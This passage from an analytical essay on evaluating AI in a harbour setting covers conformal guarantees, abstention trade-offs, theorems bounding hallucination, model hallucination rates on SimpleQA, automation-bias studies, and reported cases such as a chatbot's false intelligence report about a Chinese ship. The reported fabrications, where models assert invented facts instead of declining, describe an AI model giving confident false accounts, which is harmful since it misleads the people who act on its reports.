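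Adding foggy cases to the calibration set in the right proportion restores the guarantee on the average error rate, but the rate in fog can still be much higher. If one vessel in ten arrives in fog, an error rate of 2 per cent in clear weather and 32 per cent in fog gives 5 per cent overall. One remedy is to calibrate separately for each band of visibility. For text, *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method by Cherian and colleagues that extends the guarantee to chosen groups of questions. Either way, the tester must define the groups beforehand and have enough cases in each.

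A new kind of question breaks exchangeability, as fog does. A score of 0.9 may be good evidence that an answer is correct when the model copies an arrival time from a document, but poor evidence when the officer asks which ship would be easiest to tow. Exchangeability can also fail when the questions look familiar. If an officer consults the system only on confusing nights, the questions will be harder on average than those in the calibration set, which came from every night.

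In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such failures on models that answer from documents, as the harbour's does. In one experiment, they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could then fall below the target, particularly at high targets and most clearly in mathematics. So replacing the language model can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same.

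They also replaced 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the true claims in test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the results fell below the target. Putting the same share of false claims into the calibration set brought the results back up to the target, but it left many more answers empty, and in practice nobody knows the right share in advance.

### Abstention as a trade of coverage for error

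An empty answer is a form of abstention, and a system that abstains often enough can meet almost any target. A tester therefore needs two numbers. Coverage, in this sense, is the share of cases the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions to the harbour's language model:

| Lowest score at which the model answers | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error rate |
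|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 500 | 5 | 50% | 1% |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 95 wrong answers but also 405 right ones, leaving the officer with 500 questions to settle by other means. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well and how quickly people handle those questions, which are probably harder than average.

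If the scores were random, the error rate would stay near 10 per cent in every row while coverage fell. The harbour should choose the row using one set of questions and measure the error rate on another, because the row that looks best may do so partly by chance. Five errors in 500 answers from the second set would give an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the error rate.

Chen and colleagues found that at high targets their filters often removed everything from an answer or left too little to be useful. The usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, so they also reported the share of answers that kept at least one claim, and whether the remaining claims were enough to answer the question. In the harbour, the software must also show when it has abstained, because an officer could read a blank line under "hazardous cargo" as meaning there is none.

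### Evidence for a recogniser and for a language model

In the policy report *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, Carchidi (2026) argues that complex machine-learning models come with no guarantee of performance. He cites Narayanan and Kapoor's observation that language models are rarely used in safety-critical work because testers can't anticipate all the conditions the models will face. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee, but only for conditions like those in the calibration set, so the objection still applies to a model that answers any request.

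The recogniser has the advantage because the harbour can check that its test covers every combination of visibility, light and vessel length. Requests to a language model have no such set of combinations to check. But if the model's only job is to write the standard report, the harbour can draw a random sample from the documents that arrive, which covers common layouts and gaps without anyone having to list them. It cannot draw a similar sample of the questions that officers might think of next year.

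Labels also take less work to produce for the recogniser. Many ships broadcast their position and type, so software can label them without anyone looking at the picture. Small fishing boats often don't broadcast, and the recogniser is most likely to miss them, so the harbour would need radar or a person to label them. The harbour can then rerun the same labelled images through each new version and count the errors automatically. But a new language model writes new sentences, so someone has to repeat the checking.

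For the recogniser, a credible bound would come from separate vessels in each band of visibility, with the version and threshold fixed beforehand and labels that don't depend on the camera. If it missed 30 of 600 vessels in fog, its miss rate there would be 5 per cent, with an upper bound of just under 7. Collecting 600 vessels could be difficult, because at the earlier rate of 150 vessels in 400 hours of fog it would take 1,600 hours. A harbour with 200 hours of fog a year would need eight years. It would probably add images with artificial fog or images from other harbours, and would then have to show that the recogniser does about as well on them as on the harbour's own foggy images.

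To test the language model, the harbour could fix its version and instructions, generate 3,000 reports from a random sample of recent nights, and have people check every claim. If the checkers caught 90 per cent of a set of planted fabrications and found no real ones, the upper bound on the fabrication rate would be $3/(0.9 \times 3{,}000)$, or about one report in 900, provided that real fabrications are no harder to spot than planted ones. This bound would apply to the standard report on nights like those in the sample, but not to the model's answer to a question that an officer types in during an emergency.

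## Whether the error rate of one type can bound the other

Both of those tests are expensive, so the harbour board has good reason to ask whether a rate it already knows could bound one it doesn't. The answer depends on the two rates. The board might want to use the recogniser's error rate in clear weather to bound its error rate in fog, or a language model's error rate in telling valid text from invalid text to bound the rate of errors in what it writes. It might also want to use the rate of missed boats to bound the rate of invented cargoes, or the error rates of both components to bound the share of reports that are wrong.

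### From clear weather to fog

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, limited a classifier's error rate in new conditions by its error rate in familiar ones. The classifier answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a vessel. It belongs to a family, for instance all the versions of one network that training could produce. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every classifier $h$ in the family satisfies

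$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m) + \log(2/\alpha)}{m}} + \lambda.$$

- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the share of familiar (clear) images that $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the share of new (foggy) images that it gets wrong.
- $\hat d$ is the estimated divergence between the two kinds of image. To find half of it, take two classifiers from the family and compare how often they disagree in clear weather with how often they disagree in fog. Half the divergence is the largest gap that any pair produces.
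- The square root allows for estimating the divergence from only $m$ unlabelled images of each kind. It grows with $v$, the family's VC dimension, which is the largest number of images that the family can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the error in clear weather plus the error in fog of whichever single classifier in the family has the lowest total.

The proof compares $h$ with that best classifier, $h^*$. If both make few errors in clear weather, they rarely disagree there. Moving to fog can raise their disagreement by at most half the divergence. If $h^*$ is rarely wrong in fog, $h$ can't be wrong much more often than it disagrees with $h^*$.

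The divergence can be too large for the theorem to give a useful limit. Ben-David and colleagues' version compares the probabilities of only those sets of images on which two classifiers disagree, so testers can estimate it without labels. The largest difference in probability over every possible set of images is a more obvious measure, but nobody can estimate it accurately from a finite sample. Fog can make the divergence large because it is very easy to recognise. Suppose one network in the family would mark 99 per cent of foggy images and 1 per cent of clear ones, and another would mark nothing. They disagree on every image the first one marks, so half the divergence is at least 98 points. If the harbour's recogniser gets 2 per cent of clear images wrong, the theorem limits its error rate in fog only to 100 per cent.

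Neither of those two networks needs to be good at finding boats. The bound covers every classifier in the family, including any that work in clear weather and fail in fog, so it stays the same even if the harbour's recogniser is one of the better ones. A useless bound is therefore not evidence that the recogniser does badly in fog.

The limit is loose even for a slight change of weather. If light haze changes the disagreement between any two networks by at most 10 points, and $\lambda$ is 2 per cent, the limit without the square-root term is $2 + 10 + 2 = 14$ per cent, seven times the clear-weather rate. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is small for a modern network, and a million images of each kind, the square-root term adds another 68 points at 95 per cent confidence.

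The board also can't estimate $\lambda$ without labelled images of fog, and if it had enough of them, it could measure the recogniser's error rate in fog directly. The board would learn little about misses from a limit of 14 per cent on all errors on a channel where vessels are rare.

Ben-David and colleagues used their theory mainly to decide how much weight training should give to a few labelled cases from the new conditions. When they tested this on software that sorts texts by sentiment, training on a suitable mixture of cases from the old and new conditions worked better than training on either alone. Their work is more useful for improving a recogniser's performance in fog than for certifying one that has been used only in sunshine.

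### From the classifier inside a language model to its errors

A second theorem links classification to generated text, and people could easily mistake it for the link the board wants. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a finite set of plausible texts, some valid ($\mathcal V$) and some containing errors ($\mathcal E$). They assume that the training data contain no errors. A language model gives every text $x$ a probability $\hat p(x)$, and they turn this into a classifier with a simple rule: accept $x$ as valid if $\hat p(x) > 1/|\mathcal E|$, and otherwise reject it. Half the test cases for this classifier are texts from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"), the share of the model's own output that contains errors satisfies

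$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|} - \delta.$$

The last term measures calibration at one threshold. It is the difference between the classifier's acceptance rate on training texts and its acceptance rate on the model's own output.

With 20 per cent misclassification, a ratio of valid texts to errors of 0.01 and a calibration term of 0.02, the model errs at least $0.40 - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.37$, or 37 per cent, of the time. These figures would arise if a model had to name a ship's cargo from 101 possibilities, one true and 100 false, which puts the classifier's threshold for accepting a cargo at 1 per cent. Suppose the model gives the true cargo a probability of 56 per cent, 40 of the false ones 1.05 per cent each, and the other 60 a total of 2 per cent. The classifier then accepts the true cargo and wrongly accepts 40 of the 100 false ones. Since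 false cargoes make up half the test, misclassification is 20 per cent. The model writes a false cargo 44 per cent of the time, which is above the minimum of 37 per cent.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal E|$, more than twice as much. If the valid texts that the classifier rejects make up a share $r$ of the training data, they make up $r/2$ of the test. The model's total probability for rejected texts must be within $\delta$ of $r$. Valid texts can account for at most $|\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$ of this, because there are only $|\mathcal V|$ of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal E|$. The rest, at least $r - \delta - |\mathcal V|/|\mathcal E|$, goes to rejected errors. Adding the two parts gives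 the theorem.

The classifier in the theorem is the language model itself with a threshold on its probabilities, and it sorts the texts that the model could write. So if the harbour's image recogniser misclassifies 20 per cent of vessels, the board can't use that figure in the formula. The theorem would apply to a vision-language model that describes the harbour, but the classifier would again sort the model's own descriptions.

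The theorem also sets only a lower limit on the model's error rate, so a low error rate for the classifier doesn't guarantee a low one for the model. Suppose that, with the same 101 cargoes, the model writes "explosives" 90 per cent of the time and "grain", the true cargo, 10 per cent of the time. The classifier accepts both and rejects the other 99. Its only mistake is accepting "explosives", one of the 100 false cargoes, which gives it an error rate of 0.5 per cent on the test. $\delta$ is zero, yet 90 per cent of the model's reports are false.

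The floor also depends on how well the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the quantity that training minimises. Later training can make calibration worse. They reproduce OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. If $\delta$ were 0.40 for the harbour's model, the floor in the first example would drop below zero. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly calibrated.

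*Nature* published a later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), which keeps the bound but renumbers the theorems. Both versions also extend the bound to prompts. The ratio then becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt. The question "Is the cargo flammable?" has one wrong answer and, if the model may say it doesn't know, two valid ones. This makes the ratio 2, so the bound no longer constrains the error rate. A separate theorem covers questions with exactly one right answer and no option to decline.

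The best-known consequence concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. If a share $u$ of the $N$ training examples are facts that appear only once, and every question has at least $k$ wrong answers, then with 99 per cent probability

$$\text{err} + \delta \;\ge\; u - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt N} - \frac{2}{k}.$$

Kalai and colleagues summarise the bound with an example: if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in its training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of all birthday facts wrong. Assuming perfect calibration, the formula gives 19 per cent with a billion examples but only 8 per cent with a million.

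The lower bound does not predict the actual error rate, either. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, treated an earlier version of the bound as an equation and found that its coefficients varied widely with the model and the data. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that language models often invent book and article references, even though most real references appear many times in the training data. They suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of references. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) attributes hallucination mainly to limited memory.

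Other critics accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) agrees that calibration and abstention help, but objects that they don't correct a model whose internal picture of the world is wrong, and that a model can misread even the right document. This is a fair objection to the remedy, but it doesn't change the lower bound on the hallucination rate. Suzuki, He and Tian (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that enough good training data can make hallucinations as improbable as one likes. Their result is compatible with the lower bound, because the bound for birthdays falls as fewer of them appear only once in the training data.

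### From missed boats to invented cargoes

The miss rate of the harbour's recogniser and the fabrication rate of its language model do not bound each other, because components can be built with any two percentages $a$ and $b$ as these rates. A recogniser that marks every vessel will have a miss rate of $a$ if an added line of code deletes a random share $a$ of the marks. A program that copies the documents into a fixed form without error will have a fabrication rate of $b$ if it also adds an invented radio call to a random share $b$ of the reports.

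These components are artificial, but the harbour could do much the same with real ones by keeping its cameras and switching to another supplier's language model. The measured miss rate would stay the same no matter what the new model fabricated.

Bounding one rate by the other therefore requires a further assumption about how the two are related. If the board knew that the fabrication rate was always at least a tenth of the miss rate, a 30 per cent miss rate in fog would imply a fabrication rate of at least 3 per cent. To justify that ratio, somebody would have to measure both rates in many harbours and give a reason to expect it to hold in the next one.

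A weaker premise can justify suspicion without establishing a bound. Suppose one supplier made both components, and one supplier in five is careless. Careless suppliers' recognisers fail a fog test 80 per cent of the time, and their language models fail a fabrication test 60 per cent of the time. For careful suppliers, the figures are 20 and 10 per cent. Before any test, the chance that the language model will fail is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 20$ per cent. If the recogniser then fails in fog, the chance that the supplier is careless rises from 20 to 50 per cent, and the chance that the language model will fail rises to 35 per cent. The board would be right to test the language model sooner, but the model would still be more likely to pass than fail. If unrelated suppliers made the two components, the recogniser's failure might not change the 20 per cent.

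Khlaaf's inference from a purpose-built system to a general one uses another premise, that the general one does worse at the same task. The logic is sound, but the ranking has to hold in the conditions the inference is about. Suppose the purpose-built recogniser misses 2 per cent of vessels in clear weather and 30 per cent in fog, while a general model misses 8 per cent in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. A tester who compared them only in clear weather, then tested only the purpose-built one in fog, would wrongly conclude that the general model misses at least 30 per cent in fog. Testing the general model in fog would reveal the mistake but also make the inference unnecessary. The inference saves work only when the tester already has good grounds for the ranking, such as a published comparison in similar fog.

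### Accuracy and fabrication across language models

If accuracy were a reliable guide to fabrication among language models, the board could at least choose between them without testing each one for inventions. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Their table gives the share of correct answers and a score that subtracts the wrong ones, from which the rest follows:

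| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, of answers given | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 28% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 47% | 86% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% | 48% |

The published scores are rounded, so the calculated figures may be off by a few points. Kalai and colleagues also warn that they used default settings and did not run a controlled comparison. Still, the most and least accurate models gave almost the same share of wrong answers. In the last column, which uses the same kind of denominator as AA-Omniscience, the most accurate model looks worst and the least accurate looks best.

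One rate can also change much more than the other within a single model. In the same experiment, the software had each model answer twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 per cent, while its correct answers fell from 71 to 61 per cent. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have rejected this change, even though it removed two-thirds of the errors. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made many more errors, because GPT-5-mini often abstained.

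In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found a similar mismatch between general ability and factual reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on a broad index of ability but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B is older than Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast and ranks below them on most tests, but it had a better net score on factual questions.

According to the website Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57 per cent and a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. The earlier GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. If the questions were comparable, both figures rose, but the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly fell from about 49 per cent to 37. Whether fabrication got better or worse therefore depends on whether wrong answers are measured as a share of all questions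 or only of those the model didn't answer correctly.

A fabrication rate from one test may not even carry over to another. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented microbe names, with a prompt that allowed them to reply "NA" for unknown species. Depending on the model, between 0.5 and 92 per cent of the names still received an answer. The small gpt-5-nano did best, ahead of GPT-5, which rejected 97.5 per cent of the names, and Grok 4, which rejected 96 per cent. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had answered nearly everything and got almost half of all the questions wrong. The settings may have differed, but permission to decline and the strangeness of the names probably each explain part of the contrast.

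Hallucination rates also depend on the kind of question. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions that tend to provoke hallucinations, and three of them, including OpenAI's o3, had factual hallucination rates above 80 per cent. Every model had trouble with confusing questions and questions with a false premise. Plain knowledge questions caused the least trouble.

All these results compare one property of a language model with another. None of them involve image recognisers, so they can't show directly how missed boats relate to invented cargoes. But if accuracy doesn't reliably predict fabrication among language models, the board has little reason to expect a camera's accuracy to predict it.

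### From both components to the whole report

The board can say more about the reports that reach the officer. Suppose each report covers one vessel, the recogniser misses 2 per cent of vessels, and 5 per cent of reports contain a fabrication. Suppose also that every miss makes its report wrong and that nothing else does except fabrication. If $m$ is the miss rate, $f$ the fabrication rate and $w$ the share of wrong reports, then

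$$\max(m, f) \;\le\; w \;\le\; m + f.$$

In clear weather, when 2 per cent of reports miss a vessel and 5 per cent contain a fabrication, between 5 and 7 per cent of reports are wrong. The figure is 5 per cent if every report that misses a vessel also contains a fabrication, and 7 per cent if no report has both faults. If the two faults are independent, it is $1 - 0.98 \times 0.95$, or 6.9 per cent. In fog, misses rise to 30 per cent while fabrication stays at 5 per cent, so between 30 and 35 per cent of reports are wrong, or 33.5 per cent if the faults are independent.

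The recogniser's miss rate therefore sets a lower bound on the error rate of the combined system, which includes the language model. A better language model can't bring wrong reports in fog below 30 per cent unless it receives information about the missed boat from another source, such as an arrival notice. The bound rises with the number of vessels in each report. If each report covered ten vessels and the recogniser missed each one independently at a rate of 2 per cent, 18 per cent of reports would omit at least one vessel even in clear weather.

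A test of fabrication alone can overlook misrecognition. If the recogniser labels a tanker "cargo ship", a grader who compares reports only with the recogniser's marks would pass "one cargo ship inbound", which is false, and fail "one tanker inbound", which is true. The same grader would pass every "channel clear" that follows a missed boat, and could correctly report a fabrication rate of 5 per cent on a night when a third of the reports were wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that the theorem about generated text also doesn't cover errors that nobody can judge from the prompt and response alone. A boat that the camera missed is such an error, because it appears in neither.

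The range for fog also assumes that the language model fabricates as often in fog as in clear weather. But fog changes the model's input by removing some of the recogniser's marks. If an arrival notice has no matching mark, the model may write that the ship is late. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data among the causes of error. Fewer marks could also reduce fabrication by giving the model less to write about.

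Suppose the model fabricates in 4.6 per cent of reports when the vessel has a mark and in 25 per cent when it doesn't. In clear weather, its overall rate is $0.98 \times 4.6 + 0.02 \times 25$, or 5 per cent. In fog, the same model's rate is $0.7 \times 4.6 + 0.3 \times 25$, or 10.7 per cent. The harbour should therefore put the share of wrong reports in fog between 30 and 40.7 per cent, not 30 and 35. On these figures the actual share is about 33 per cent, because most of the extra fabrications are in reports that were already wrong because the vessel was missed.

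A test of the whole system in fog would supply the premise that the two separate rates lack. Rearranging the inequality gives

$$w - m \;\le\; f \;\le\; w.$$

If people checked the reports against radar and the documents and found 38 per cent of them wrong when the recogniser had missed 30 per cent of the vessels, then between 8 and 38 per cent of the reports contained a fabrication. Even 8 per cent is above the 5 per cent from clear weather. After allowing for sample size, the board could conclude that the language model fabricates more in fog, which it could not have learned from the miss rate alone.

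## Whether people catch the two kinds of error

A wrong report does no harm until somebody acts on it, and in the harbour the duty officer reads every report first. Suppose a share $p$ of the reports is wrong, the officer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong ones, and spoils a share $r$ of the right ones by overruling them. The error rate after review is

$$p' = p(1-c) + (1-p)\,r.$$

If 5 per cent of reports are wrong, and the officer corrects 60 per cent of those but overrules 2 per cent of the good ones, the error rate falls from 5 to 3.9 per cent. If the supplier then cuts the system's own errors to 1 per cent and the officer's habits stay the same, the error rate after review is 2.4 per cent, more than twice what it would be without review. The officer might still be worth having, since holding a ship for an hour by mistake does less harm than a collision. But review lowers the error rate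 only when $pc$, the share of all reports that the officer corrects, is larger than $(1-p)r$, the share that the officer wrongly overrules. Rules that require human oversight are usually written as if this condition were met. The harbour's worksheet gave the missed boat and the invented cargo the same score for detectability, which is right only if the two errors are equally likely to be caught.

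To measure $c$ and $r$, researchers plant errors and count how many people follow them.

### Caseworkers and doctors with wrong advice from a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 45 multiple-choice questions to each of 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food assistance. The questions were hard and covered who qualifies and what income counts. A control group of 31 worked unaided, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had prepared a right and a wrong suggestion for every question, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels between 53 and 100 per cent.

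| Suggestions | Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49% |
| Low quality | 53–73% | 57.1% |
| Medium quality | 80–93% | 73.2% |
| High quality | 96–100% | 76.3% |

Even poor suggestions helped on average, but the caseworkers were bad at filtering them. In the bottom row, at most 4 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, yet nearly 24 per cent of the caseworkers' answers were, so most of those errors came from rejecting good advice. On hard questions, people whose chatbot was always right still chose a wrong answer 35 per cent of the time, so $r$ is 0.35. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

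The same people also followed bad advice. A wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds on the questions the control group found easiest. Someone who would have got 75 per cent right without advice would then get 25 per cent.

Gosciak and colleagues asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the experiment tested what they remembered and how far they trusted it. An officer who could check the manifest might do better. It also isn't clear how closely the caseworkers were reading, since 37 per cent failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main results because caseworkers are often distracted at work too.

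Doctors trained to use AI can also be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to judge its output. Each worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the difference on the other three would be about 28 points.

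That figure compares physicians given bad advice with physicians given good advice. Some of the difference may come from missing out on good advice rather than from being misled. Separating the two effects would require a third group given no advice.

Long use may make people less careful. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school which found that users of language models spend less and less time checking the results and sometimes rely on an answer they know is wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender".

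### Nurses and radiologists with the evidence in front of them

Recognition errors should be easier to catch than fabrications because the officer can check a box against the picture, but evidence from hospitals is discouraging.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about an emergency from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Some experimental conditions also showed the software's estimate of the chance of an emergency as a percentage, notes pointing to the relevant data, or both. Software that gives a patient a score is a recogniser in the sense used here, and participants had everything they needed to check the score on the same screen.

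Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50 to 60 per cent, while the least accurate ones worsened it by more than 100 per cent. If performance means the gap between people's concern for patients in danger and their concern for stable ones, a drop of that size means they worried more about the stable ones. The notes made little difference, even when they didn't support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the solid red bar showing the prediction "swept everything else away".

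Radiologists are more comparable to the officer, because they too check a label against an image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced chose the correct grade about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

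To catch an error, the reviewer evidently must be able to read the image without help, not just have it on the screen. Grading a mammogram takes finer judgement than dismissing a box around a wave crest on a clear day. Fog makes the harbour's pictures harder to judge, so the officer's $c$ probably drops in the same weather that raises the recogniser's error rate.

Some early work is more encouraging. *How vulnerable are doctors to unsafe hallucinatory AI suggestions?*, a 2023 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, observed doctors using a decision support tool in a simulated intensive care unit. It concluded that the clinical team would have stopped most unsafe suggestions. Eye tracking also showed that the doctors paid more attention to unsafe suggestions than to safe ones. The results may differ because a dangerous treatment looks wrong to a specialist, while a mistaken diagnosis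 or a mammogram score that is off by one grade may look reasonable. The study calls unsafe suggestions "potentially hallucinatory", but a plausible hallucination, such as reporting grain on a ship that carries coal, does not look alarming.

### What there is to compare

Suppose the officer's screen shows ten boxes and each takes three seconds to compare with the picture, so checking them all takes half a minute. Checking a report with 20 claims takes 20 minutes if it takes a minute to find the right document and line for each claim. A busy officer will check the boxes and skim the report.

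An invented radio call takes even longer to check, because the officer has to search every document, and nothing in its wording shows that it needs checking.

This advantage of images doesn't extend to missed boats, because there is no box to check. In an older experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced important changes. When the aid failed to announce one, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, and those without it 97 per cent, although both groups had the same working gauges. So a missed boat may be harder to catch than an invented cargo, which would reverse the expected order of the two kinds of error.

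Both kinds of error are probably harder to catch when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in pictures resembling luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. The same is likely true of reading, though this experiment did not establish it. If so, an officer who meets one fabrication a month will catch a smaller share than a physician in a trial where half the cases contain errors, and the catch rates published from such trials would be higher than the harbour should expect.

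### An experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to measure how often the same people catch recognition errors and fabrications under matched conditions. Comparing the mammography result with the one from Pakistan is not an adequate substitute, because the two studies differ in their tasks, participants, baselines and share of planted errors.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) came fairly close to comparing the two kinds of error in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* Their 400 participants answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then with advice from a language model. This compares a verbal task with a visual one, but not misrecognition with fabrication, because the advice in both tasks came from a language model.

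A direct test could show working duty officers boxed images and written reports from recorded nights, with a planted error in 5 per cent of each. The researchers would match the errors by consequence, so that a tanker labelled as a fishing boat and an invented engine failure would each lead an officer who believed it to give the same wrong order. On some nights the officer would get only the box or the sentence, and on others could also open the picture or the supporting document with one click. Misses and omissions would need to be counted separately.

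A study would need about 350 planted errors of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 70 and 60 per cent. If 5 per cent of items contained planted errors, that would mean 7,000 marks and 7,000 statements. Fifty officers could each judge 140 marks and 140 statements, though the study would need a larger sample if some officers were much more careful than others. If the gap closed once officers could open the documents with one click, the harbour could attribute the gap to its filing system rather than to something specific to generated text.

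### The false report about a Chinese ship

The best-known recent case of late review is the false report, described earlier, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapons components. Lillis and Cohen (2026) wrote in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (CNN, 18 September) that the report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and "immediately set off alarm bells".

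According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays CNN's account, the analyst's chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence. After AI also put the finding into the standard format, the officers who received the report treated it as ordinary intelligence. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely, learned that AI had helped produce the report, and found the mistake.

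All the sources are anonymous, and they don't all support every part of the story. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* keeps most of CNN's attributions:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
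| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| Such hallucinations had occurred before in the intelligence community | One source |

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the special operations headquarters in Hawaii, where the information about the manifest came from, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply either.

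Accounts of the error describe it as both misrecognition and fabrication. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that the chatbot "made up a conclusion" and, a paragraph later, that it misidentified the cargo. Either description could be right. The manifest may have listed industrial pumps that the chatbot took for enrichment equipment, or nothing in the chatbot's material may have suggested anything nuclear. An unsupported claim counts as a fabrication here in both cases, but one is harder to check. A reviewer could have caught the confusion over pumps from one line of the manifest, but would have had to go through all the signals intelligence to establish that the claim had no basis. Alternatively, an intercepted message may have hinted at weapons parts, in which case the chatbot repeated a bad source.

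The analyst was the person best placed to catch the error but missed it. The standard format then probably made things worse, because readers normally assume that somebody has weighed the sources in an intelligence report, and those further up had no reason to think otherwise. Officials familiar with the systems told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking what AI produces.

This case isn't enough to calculate $c$. One error was discovered in time, but nobody has published how many false reports went through unnoticed or how many sound ones officials held up.

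### Unworkable plans in an Air Force exercise

Reviewers noticed the errors in a US Air Force exercise near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six company teams and one in-house team built software to match weapons and aircraft to a target, and crews using it competed against crews without it. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer whose team led the exercise. The software produced ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while the human crews took 16 minutes to produce three.

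Not all ten were workable. In Claude's example, the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud, which can block the sensor's view. Ignoring the weather is closer to an omission than to a hallucination, the headline's term for such errors. Specialists in choosing weapons know to ask about cloud, so they could test the plan against their own knowledge without tracing any claim to a document. They also had good reason to look for faults because they were taking part in a trial of new software.

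Claude did not say how many plans were unworkable or how many of those, if any, the reviewers let through. If a specialist needs a minute to check each plan, checking all ten adds ten minutes to the eight seconds, and the saving over 16 minutes is much smaller than the reported speeds suggest. At about a minute and a half per plan, there would be no saving. Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the lack of built-in checks, and expects later versions to take such factors into account. For the foreseeable future, he said, a person will still have to confirm that a plan is viable.

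### Review designs that helped

The poor results above come mostly from people who received a suggestion and were left to deal with it. Other arrangements do better.

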